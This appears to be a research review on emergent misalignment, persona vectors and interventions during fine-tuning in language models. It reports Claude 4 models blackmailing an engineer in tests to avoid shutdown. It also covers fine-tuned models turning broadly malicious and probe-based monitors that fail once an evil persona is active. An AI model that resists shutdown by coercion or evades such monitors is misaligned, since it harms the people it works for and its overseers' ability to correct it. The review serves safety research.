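### Are villain stories the cause?

A popular explanation for why AI models misbehave is that they were trained on many stories about evil machines. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) make a version of this claim about Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI that it had most likely learned from science fiction.

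The million-document search is weak evidence for this, because a latent that represents villains will be active on villain stories no matter where the model learned it, and most of the characters and speakers in those documents are human. Fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't cause misalignment, but that is only weak evidence against it, since fine-tuning a finished assistant on a thousand web pages is very different from including them in pre-training. The result does show that, at least for these models and amounts of data, villainous text alone is not enough to turn an assistant into a villain.

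A proper test has to change the pre-training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on four versions of a corpus. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Some scenarios covered the same subjects as the documents added to the corpus, and others covered held-out subjects.

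| Pre-training data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affects how a model predicts an AI will act. But the extra documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the increase from 45% to 51% means the model lost a slight preference for the aligned action. The unfiltered corpus already contained many descriptions of hostile machines, which may be why adding more changed little. Filtering had a larger effect, but it removed general discussion of AI as well as those descriptions.

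After identical post-training, the model trained with extra misaligned documents made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. The model trained with aligned documents still made the fewest of the four. Tice and colleagues therefore have much stronger evidence that aligned documents help than that misaligned documents do harm.

In experiments at Anthropic, training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment, and a larger collection that added documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This doesn't show that science fiction caused the misalignment, because such stories could help whatever its source. Kutasov and colleagues have more specific evidence that the persona matters. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

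### Persona vectors during pre-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when persona representations form. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, ranging from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens. Usable vectors appeared by about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pre-training. The representations may form even earlier, because the method averages over coherent text that expresses the traits, which the model couldn't write at the earliest checkpoints.

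The traits developed at different rates. The evil vector was close to its full effect at that point, while the humour vector had little effect even at the end of pre-training. After 21 billion tokens, the model continued a sentence about a man dealing with business competitors by writing that he would make things nobody else could, but with the evil vector added, it wrote that he killed them.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used random vectors as controls, along with vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels on the trait and non-trait examples. At five checkpoints, steering with the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of steering with the controls. Vectors from early checkpoints also worked on the finished OLMo assistant, although those from later checkpoints worked better.

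They conclude that the same direction persists from early pre-training to the finished assistant, but the geometry supports a weaker claim. The earliest vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, an angle of about 73 degrees. That is well above chance, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity near zero. To steer the assistant towards evil, the researchers added a vector 0.55 times as long as a typical activation. An early vector of that length moves the activation along the final direction by

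0.3 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17

and at right angles to it by

√(1 − 0.3²) × 0.55 ≈ 0.52

The shared part may be enough to produce the effect, but most of the early vector points in a different direction. Imprecision in the method could explain some of this difference, since even at a single checkpoint, evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories have similarities below 0.5 with one another.

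OLMo's post-training has three stages. It trains first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and then on rewards for answers that a program can check. Only the impolite vector weakened after the first stage. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened after the preference stage, and the reward stage changed little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call this suppression, meaning that steering with the same strength produces less of the trait. The vectors still worked, so preference training seems to have made harmful traits harder to bring out without removing them.

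These results only partly replicated in a second model, the multilingual Apertus-8B. Persona vectors already worked at its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pre-training, and early vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly carried over to the finished assistant. Evil is the trait closest to emergent misalignment, and it clearly persisted in OLMo. In Apertus, however, evil vectors from before 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. This may be partly because the researchers used a lower steering strength for evil in Apertus than in OLMo (0.3 instead of 0.55).

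### How far amplification has been shown

The evidence that persona directions date from pre-training is strongest for OLMo-3-7B. It is also good for GPT-4o, because OpenAI trained its sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, steering with latents could induce misalignment in copies that had never been trained on harmful advice, so the directions existed before that training. They may still have formed in post-training, because several of them respond to jailbreak prompts, which a model may have learned to recognise at that stage.

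The rise after harmful fine-tuning is well documented in GPT-4o and in the four open models, which have between 7 and 27 billion parameters. It is harder to say whether the rise is amplification, because a fixed dictionary has no latent for anything new that fine-tuning might have created. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Fine-tuning also does not simply return a model to its state before post-training. Zhang and colleagues scored misaligned models and their base models on 1,414 everyday questions, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of about 0.30. The base model's tendencies therefore account for roughly 9% of the variation in how badly the misaligned model behaves across questions. Much of the rest must depend on the fine-tuning data or on what post-training had already changed.

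OLMo is well suited to testing both claims together because its checkpoints are public and Li and colleagues have already made a larger version misaligned. If training on bad advice increased the model's projection onto an evil vector extracted from an early pre-training checkpoint, and training on good advice did not, that would be direct evidence that fine-tuning amplifies a feature formed in pre-training.

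## Interventions on persona features during fine-tuning

Steering a model after training shows that a direction can produce or suppress misalignment, but not that training caused the misalignment by changing that direction. In GPT-4o, for example, steering with the assistant persona latent repaired a misaligned model, but removing the latent from the original model did not cause misalignment.

Blocking the persona direction during training is a stronger test of whether fine-tuning spreads misalignment by strengthening a persona. If it does, blocking the direction should prevent the misalignment. The result is informative only if the model still learns the behavior in the training data. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that any intervention that stops learning, such as a learning rate of zero, trivially prevents emergent misalignment.

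### A persona subspace from identical answers

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran such a test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model. The first step was to find a persona in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. An ordinary persona vector compares a model's evil answers with its good ones, so it also picks up the difference in wording. Nadaf avoided this with contrastive teacher forcing, in which the model reads one fixed answer twice:

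1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. It reads that answer behind a prompt describing the speaker as, for example, a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance, and again behind a prompt describing a careful and helpful writer.
3. Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracts one average from the other.

The answer's tokens are identical in both readings, so the difference can't come from what the answer says, but it could still come from the wording of the two prompts. The difference also shows only that the model keeps track of the description, not that the model would act on it.

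Nadaf used 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) and recorded the difference within each pair at 24 layers, which gives 288 vectors per domain. A domain's persona subspace is the set of all mixtures of the four directions that best account for its vectors.

The subspaces from different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 1 for identical ones. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations would overlap by about 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the result is 657 times chance. Comparison with chance is a weak test, though, because most contrasts that a researcher describes in similar terms in every domain would probably score far above it. Nadaf built subspaces for writing style and for topic in the same way, and their overlaps were 0.801 and 0.455.

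In a second, more useful comparison, Nadaf merged the four persona subspaces into one shared core and measured how much of it lay inside the corresponding cores for style and topic. The overlap was about 18% for style and about 10% for topic. The persona core therefore has a stylistic component but is mostly not stylistic, at least for the styles tested.

### Removing and injecting the subspace

For the interventions, Nadaf extracted a separate subspace of up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and saved them before fine-tuning began. The main training data was risky financial advice. Nadaf used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. On every forward pass during training, the program removed the persona subspace from the activations:

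h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the subspace's directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. In the activation-capping example, the activation (1, 2, 0.5) had a projection of 1 onto the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Removing that direction leaves (0.4, 2, −0.3), whose projection is zero. Removal always sets the projection to zero, while steering shifts it by a fixed amount and capping only raises low projections to a floor.

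Nadaf stopped removing the subspace before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned without it. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in each experiment, with and without the intervention.

| Intervention | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace removed throughout training | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout training | 27.7% | 27.5% |
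| Persona subspace removed from a finished misaligned model | 27.9% | 17.7% |
| Random subspace removed from a finished misaligned model | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Persona subspace removed from the weight updates | 26.7% | 26.6% |

The zero in the first row comes from 2,100 answers across three training runs. The rate stayed at 0.0% when Nadaf switched to extreme-sports advice and was 0.024% after a second pass through the financial data. The subspace overlaps substantially with the Assistant direction of Lu and colleagues (cosine similarity 0.565), so removing it might have worked by disturbing the Assistant persona in general. Nadaf took the overlapping part out of the subspace and repeated the experiment, and the rate was again zero.

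Timing matters, since removing the same subspace from a model that was already misaligned cut the rate by only 36% (third row). Other parts of the model may sustain the behaviour once it has formed, or the later intervention may be weaker. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Nadaf also injected the leading direction of each layer's subspace into the original model. As the strength rose from 0.1 to 0.3 times the length of a typical activation, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%. At 0.3, 98% of the answers were still coherent, and a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment. At 0.5, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent. The injection is ordinary steering, but it shows that a direction found without any misaligned model can make this model broadly misaligned.

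### Why blocking the weight updates did nothing

In the last row of the table, Nadaf filtered the gradient instead of the activations, so that the trained matrices could not learn to write along the persona subspace. Misalignment appeared as usual. This run trained only two of the seven types of matrix used in the main experiment, so where the intervention acts is not the only difference between the two.

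One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning can raise the persona's activity indirectly. The new weights may change activations in some other direction, which the original weights in later layers then turn into activity along the persona subspace. Removing the subspace from the activations blocks this route at the three chosen layers, but filtering the new weights' output does not.

Nadaf then tried three edits to the weights after training. The first subtracted the persona component from the total weight change, but that component was only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. The second tried to separate a persistent bad disposition from the ability to depict a bad author, but damaged the ability more than the disposition. The third removed the persona subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream. The edited model became misaligned at the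 same injection strength as before, and when Nadaf extracted the persona again, about 97% of it lay in the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

All three edits translated activation directions into weights in the same simple way, so a better translation might still work. Nadaf also judged the edits by the probabilities the model gave to prewritten good and bad answers, and did not score newly generated ones. Still, the failures are a reason not to assume that a readable direction is easy to delete.

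### What Nadaf's model failed to learn

The most serious limitation of the removal experiment is that the model didn't learn the training task either. It gave bad financial advice in 90.2% of answers to financial questions after ordinary fine-tuning, but in 0.0% when the persona subspace was removed during training. Nadaf had decided beforehand that a drop of more than five percentage points would count as failure.

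There are two possible explanations for the absence of misalignment. Reckless financial advice and broad malice may both depend on one persona, so blocking that persona prevents both. Alternatively, the intervention may have stopped the model from learning to give bad advice at all, so there was no bad behavior to generalize. The second explanation is plausible because Nadaf defined the subspace with prompts about reckless and harmful guidance, and the training data fits that description.

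A model trained on harmless data still performed its task under the same intervention, but this result is inconclusive because Nadaf measured success at both tasks with the same alignment rating. A well-behaved model would automatically pass the harmless task. A better check would test whether the model could still write a convincing villain on request, but Nadaf did not run that test on this model.

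The random control is also weaker than it looks. It removed the same number of directions, but a random subspace contains only a tiny part of a typical activation, much less than the persona subspace does. A fair control would remove a subspace that contains as much of a typical activation as the persona subspace. Nadaf also used only one random subspace for all the runs.

Nadaf's study has one author and covers one 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf's own fine-tunes of the model didn't reproduce the contrast that defined emergent misalignment. Misalignment rates were 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as teaching material. Because Nadaf extracted the persona from a chat model, the results don't show whether it formed in pre-training or post-training.

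### Concept ablation with the narrow skill intact

Casademunt and colleagues introduced the general method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. They used principal components or SAE latents to find directions for an unwanted concept, projected them out during training, and tested the model with the projection switched off. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

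Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. They extracted a single persona direction from the answers of copies already misaligned by training on insecure code, then trained a new copy on the same code with that direction removed from the later layers. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction of the same length. Over three training runs, the misalignment rate ranged from 0.8% to 2.0% with the persona direction removed and from 5.1% to 10.0% with a random direction removed. The new copy mostly kept the narrow skill, with an insecure code rate of 8.0% compared with 10.4% in the control.

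This is better evidence than Nadaf's on the central question, because the model still learned much of the task while carrying less of it into other behavior. But the effect is much smaller, and the misalignment rate was low to begin with. The training data may explain why the skill survived here but not in Nadaf's experiment. A model can learn to write insecure code without expressing ill will, whereas giving reckless advice is part of what the removed persona already does.

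### BLOCK-EM: a penalty on chosen latents

BLOCK-EM, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method, lets activations change but penalizes movement of certain SAE latents in the wrong direction. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the original model with a copy fine-tuned on bad financial advice, took the latents that had risen or fallen most, and kept those that passed their steering tests in both directions. They then ranked these by the largest effect each had within a limit on incoherent answers, and kept the top 20.

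They then started again from the original model and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

For a latent z that had risen in the misaligned copy, the penalty at each token of the answer is

max(0, z in the model being trained − z in the original model)²

Suppose a latent has a value of 2 in the original model. If training raises it to 5, the penalty is (5 − 2)² = 9, but lowering it to 1 adds no penalty. For latents that had fallen in the misaligned copy, the subtraction is reversed, so only decreases are penalized. The setting λ controls how much weight the penalty gets relative to learning the task.

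Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of test questions were misaligned. At λ = 1,000, 21% were misaligned, with almost no loss of coherence. At λ = 100,000, only 2.8% were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent. Much of this incoherence seems to have come from the layers after the penalised one, which adapted to the altered activations. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its normal level.

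Penalising the 20 latents from the financial model also worked for other training subjects. Averaged over six subjects, a penalty of λ = 13,000 cut misalignment by 93%, increased incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points, and reduced success at the trained task by a relative 4.1%. The trained task was usually to give bad advice, so the models kept the narrow bad behaviour while largely losing the broad misalignment, which Nadaf's experiment could not show. Penalising random latents, or latents chosen only for how much they had changed, had little or only partial effect, so the result depends on using steering tests to choose the latents.

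Misalignment returned when training continued for more passes through the data, even under a strong penalty. It also returned when the later layers were frozen, so changes to those layers were not needed to get around the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then took a model in which misalignment had returned and, as it generated each token, replaced its activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model. The misalignment disappeared, so its source lay at or before that layer. They searched the layer again and found other latents that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising both sets of latents kept the rate of misalignment lower.

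The original 20 latents were therefore an important cause of misalignment early in training, but the model could become misaligned without strengthening them. The later latents might represent the same persona in different directions or be a separate cause, and the experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. Nadaf's model stayed aligned over two passes, but it still gave no bad financial advice, so it is a poor test of whether the effect of blocking lasts.

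### Preventative steering

To keep a model from becoming evil during fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which adds the evil persona vector to the model's activations throughout training and removes it afterwards. The vector already pushes the activations toward evil, so the weights need to shift less in that direction.

As a simplified example, suppose that the model fits the training data best when an activation's projection onto the evil vector is 5, and that the projection is 2 before fine-tuning.

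| Shift applied during training | Projection the weights learn | Total during training | After the shift is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| +3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| +6 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| −3 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Adding 3 removes the need for training to change the weights along this direction. Adding 6 is too much, so training pushes the model's own projection below its starting value. Subtracting 3, which might seem the natural way to prevent evil, makes the finished model worse.

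In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on strongly evil answers and measured how the loss would change if each activation moved along the evil vector. Without steering, the training signal pushed activations towards evil, but adding the vector at their usual strength of 2 reversed the direction of the push. After training, the steered model's own activations lay 7.0 units further from evil than the original model's, while the unsteered model's lay 5.7 units closer.

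Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering away from the persona direction, and the misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. In Qwen2.5-32B it rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. All three training runs at each size showed the increase. Steering with random vectors of the same length did not raise the rate. Unlike projecting a direction out, subtracting a multiple of it gives training something to compensate for.

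However, when Grant and colleagues removed the part of the activation gradient along the evil vector, at every layer and without any steering, the model still became about as evil (a score of 89.6 out of 100, compared with 90.0 without the removal). As with Nadaf's filtered weight updates, removing the direct push was not enough. Forcing that part of the gradient to point away from evil held the score to 0.5. Forcing it towards evil while the model trained on harmless data raised the score from 0.0 to 97.7, but also badly damaged coherence. Movement along the vector can therefore determine whether the model becomes evil, but training can also make a model evil without a direct push in that direction.

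### How selective is it?

After training on strongly evil data, the model's evil score was 91.7 without preventative steering, 33.3 with steering at strength 2, and 2.8 at strength 9. Steering with a random vector or a sycophancy vector, both scaled to the same length, gave almost no protection. To see what else the steering blocked, Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil training answers in capital letters. After training, an unsteered model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% for a model steered at strength 2. Steering strong enough to block nearly all the evil also blocked the capitals.

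The method also works better for some traits than for others. In the same model, a hallucination vector lowered the tendency to make up facts only from 99.3 to 86.0.

Inoculation prompting is a counterpart that needs no access to activations. The developer adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then removes it after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets, without affecting the narrow behaviour. But Riché and colleagues found that the bad behaviour could return under prompts that resembled or negated the training instruction, similar to the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues described.

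Riché and colleagues also compared the methods in nine experiments where the data taught one wanted and one unwanted habit, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice. Among the existing methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering offered the best compromises on average, ahead of concept ablation. Their own method, which attaches a removable component already trained to misbehave, did better than these, but with wide margins of error. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also ranked their own method, BLOCK-EM, above preventative steering and inoculation prompting. The two comparisons don't support a general ranking because they used different tasks and each team's own method came first.

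### An audit of side effects

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserves scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues checked whether the method also preserves a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching persona vector at strengths from 0 to 3.

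The fine-tuning raised trait expression from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. Preventative steering only partly reduced this, even at full strength. The last column gives the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where lower is safer.

| Model | Trait | Trait expression at strength 3 | Attack success, strength 0 to strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% to 14% |
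| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% to 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% to 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% to 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% to 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% to 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the improvement in safety came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on made-up answers weakened the models' refusals and that the steering counteracted this. The vector may include a general tendency to answer when the model should decline, in which case adding it during training would keep the weights from learning that tendency.

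The sycophancy results are smaller and less reassuring. Llama became slightly easier to attack on HarmBench but complied with fewer unsafe requests on the XSTest benchmark. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate ended where it began, while unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Coherence and MMLU scores barely moved in any experiment, so a developer who checked only those would have missed all these changes. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small shifts are uncertain, but the large falls for hallucination appeared in all three models.

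Tang and colleagues also tried steering at inference, subtracting the vector while the model generated text. This pushed trait expression below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89% except for hallucination in Llama, where it dropped to 40% at full strength. The figures for preventative steering are much worse, but Tang and colleagues tested that method on models in training that would otherwise have shown the traits at least 89% of the time. They applied inference steering to the original models, which showed the traits at most 34% of the time, and didn't measure refusals under it. A fair comparison would subtract the vector from the fine-tuned models and run the same safety tests on both methods.

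## Probes tested across prompted and fine-tuned personas

Concept ablation and preventative steering both take a direction from one state of a model and keep using it while the model changes. Monitoring similarly assumes that a probe trained on one state will work on another. A developer might train a deception probe on a well-behaved assistant, then run it on live conversations to detect when the assistant stops behaving well. If the probe works only while the Assistant persona is active, it will fail in the cases it was meant to detect.

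*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at ICML 2026, suggests that probes may not work equally well across personas. The study extracted vectors for traits such as assertiveness from a model's default persona, then repeated this with the model prompted to play other personas. The vector for each trait changed with the persona, in ways that were consistent across traits and personas. These changes corresponded to differences in how well the probes worked and in how steering affected behaviour. Part of the change may come from wording, since an assertive pirate and an assertive lawyer don't write alike, but a monitor that depends on wording will still fail when the wording changes.

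### A changed belief or a broken probe

Suppose a truth probe gives the sentence "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" a score of −2, meaning clearly false. A developer then fine-tunes the model to play a Victorian naturalist, and the score rises to 0. The model may now represent the sentence as more plausible, or it may represent truth along a different direction, so the old probe no longer measures it.

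Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the probe is (1, 0), so the score is the first number. Before fine-tuning, true statements lie at (2, 0) and false ones at (−2, 0). If the model's belief about the aether has changed, the aether sentence moves to (0, 0) and the others stay where they were. If the truth direction has turned by 90 degrees, true statements move to (0, 2) and false ones, including the aether sentence, move to (0, −2). In this second case, a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model would be (0, 1).

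| | Aether, old probe | Known truth, old probe | Aether, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2 | 2 | – |
| Belief changed | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Direction turned | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The old probe gives the aether the same score in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need either statements whose truth nobody disputes or a retrained probe. Fine-tuning can also cause a mix of the two.

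Scores can also change because the model writes different text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates this from changes inside the model by splitting the shift in mean activation into two parts. One part compares old and new answers as read by a single model, and the other compares the old and new models as they read the same answers. In one form:

total shift = [old model on new answers − old model on old answers] + [new model on new answers − old model on new answers]

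### A probe for preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested transfer between personas directly. They studied preferences because these differ sharply between personas and can be measured from choices. They showed a model two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and asked it to complete one. From many such choices they calculated each task's utility, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses that task. They trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the user's message, and called the probe's weights the preference vector.

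The researchers trained the probe on 4,000 tasks. Its predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When they left a whole topic out of training and tested on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a similar probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which encodes a task's content but not the utility the model under study assigns to it. That probe's predictions were worse for both models.

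The simple instruction "You adore cheese" raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese. Across many such instructions, the changes in the probe's scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices.

### Transfer between prompted personas

For the main test, Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play six personas with different preferences: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and a cruel man called Damien Kross. They measured each persona's utilities separately and applied the probe trained on the Assistant.

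A probe trained on the Assistant could predict another persona's preferences well because the two share tastes, rather than because the probe transfers. Gilg and colleagues therefore used the correlation between the two sets of utilities as a baseline, which is the score a probe would get by always predicting the Assistant's preferences. For the evil persona, which tends to like what the Assistant dislikes, the baseline was −0.146. The Assistant's probe reached 0.243, so it must have picked up something about the evil persona's own preferences. Across seven personas, including the default Assistant, the probes beat the baseline in all 42 combinations of training persona and test persona.

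These results show that the personas share a modest amount of information about preferences. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The average correlation over all 42 combinations was about 0.44. In the 30 combinations that leave out the Assistant, Gilg and colleagues found that transferred probes, on average, predicted the preferences of the persona they came from better than those of the persona whose activations they were reading. The average correlations with the two personas' utilities were 0.67 and 0.43 respectively. An abstract published by MATS, the research programme that supported the work, describes the representation as "largely shared across personas", which is hard to reconcile with that result. The paper itself refers to "some preference information".

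The probes' weight vectors have low cosine similarity, averaging 0.09 and reaching at most 0.31 for any pair, but the probes could still rely on a shared representation. If two of the numbers in an activation always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second will give identical scores, even though their weight vectors are at right angles. Testing whether one probe can detect another's trait therefore gives stronger evidence about a shared representation than measuring the angle between their vectors.

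### When transfer defeats a monitor

A probe can transfer across personas and still be a bad monitor. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same subject, and filled the model's turn with an answer that complied with the request. The preference probe scored the harmful versions an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones under the Assistant persona, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. The text-embedding probe scored the harmful versions lower under both personas, by 3.23 points for the Assistant and 1.01 for the evil persona.

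The most likely explanation is that both personas use the direction to represent what they favour, and the evil persona favours harm. A developer who had noticed that harmful tasks score low under the Assistant might use low scores to flag harmful tasks, but this would stop working once a malicious persona took over. Retraining the probe on the same utilities from the Assistant wouldn't help, because the failure comes from a change in what the model represents rather than a fault in the probe.

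The reversal was less general than the transfer result, appearing only in Gemma and only when the researchers read the activation after the answer. The gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed without changing sign at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen.

Steering also worked across personas in Gemma. The researchers added the Assistant's preference vector to the tokens of the first task and subtracted it from those of the second. Increasing the strength from −0.06 to 0.06 times the length of a typical activation raised the average chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to 95% across the six personas. A random direction had no effect on the default Assistant's choices. Even the evil persona chose helpful tasks when steered toward them, so the vector doesn't merely make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

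On open-ended questions, the same steering vector affected the personas differently. It raised a judge's evilness rating of the evil persona's answers from 3.1 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. A safety test on the Assistant alone would have missed this increase.

The preference vector can control Gemma's choices, but the choices don't seem to depend on it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector's direction from Gemma's activations, the choices stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Other directions presumably carry enough of the same information for the model to choose as before.

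### The fine-tuned sadist

Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples, half of them answers from a sadistic character and half bad medical and financial advice. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful option 78% of the time. A probe trained on the default Assistant predicted the Assistant's utilities with a correlation of 0.94, and one trained on the sadist predicted the sadist's with a correlation of 0.71. The probes barely transferred between the two personas. The Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had one of 0.05 with the Assistant's.

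Either probe would be useless for monitoring the other persona. The cause of the failure is less clear. The sadist's ranking of topics was roughly the reverse of the Assistant's, so a probe that always predicted the Assistant's tastes would probably also have scored below zero. By the standard used for Gemma, a score of −0.10 might not be a complete failure. The experiments also used different models, with Gemma used for the seven-persona test. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to fit several personas' preferences into a shared set of directions, while a larger one can keep them separate.

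A probe can still transfer to a persona created by fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the original model beat the baseline for all 11 publicly released character fine-tunes tested. For one character, which hides malice in helpful-sounding advice, the baseline was −0.14 and the probe reached 0.25, almost the same figures as for the prompted evil persona in Gemma. The Llama results somewhat overstate transfer, because the researchers reported the result from the best layer for each character.

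Steering also failed in Qwen, but the sadist was not the cause, because the test used the default model. It covered only 10 pairs of tasks. At the layer where the probe was most accurate, steering changed the chance of choosing a task by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering gave no consistent improvement. The probe was slightly more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, so an accurate probe may still be useless for steering. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering with one direction is known to be weaker in such models.

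### Does a model believe what its persona says?

Preferences are supposed to vary with the persona, so a change in a probe's score is often correct. Truth is a cleaner test because whether a statement is true doesn't depend on who is speaking. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether a model playing Charles Darwin represents Darwin's mistakes as true.

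The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 15 historical personas, ten of them real people and five general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each persona was tested on false statements it would have believed, such as one about the aether, and, on matching topics, false statements it would have rejected. The truth probe was a logistic regression trained on 800 true and 800 false statements about ordinary facts. If the model only becomes more credulous, both kinds of test statement should score higher on the probe, but if it takes on the persona's beliefs, the scores of the first kind should rise more.

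The researchers compared three kinds of fine-tuning. Role-play fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. The third kind trained the model on bad medical advice, which made it emergently misaligned. The researchers rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), and separately asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

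| Fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score of false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models fine-tuned to role-play gave the persona's identity in 98% of answers to questions about details such as their name and birthplace, but the probe still placed most of the persona's false beliefs closer to falsehood than known truths. In an example from the LessWrong post about the study, a model in character, challenged about the aether, answers that the question is beyond its competence. The misaligned model, challenged on its claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of cities was reasonable, repeats the claim.

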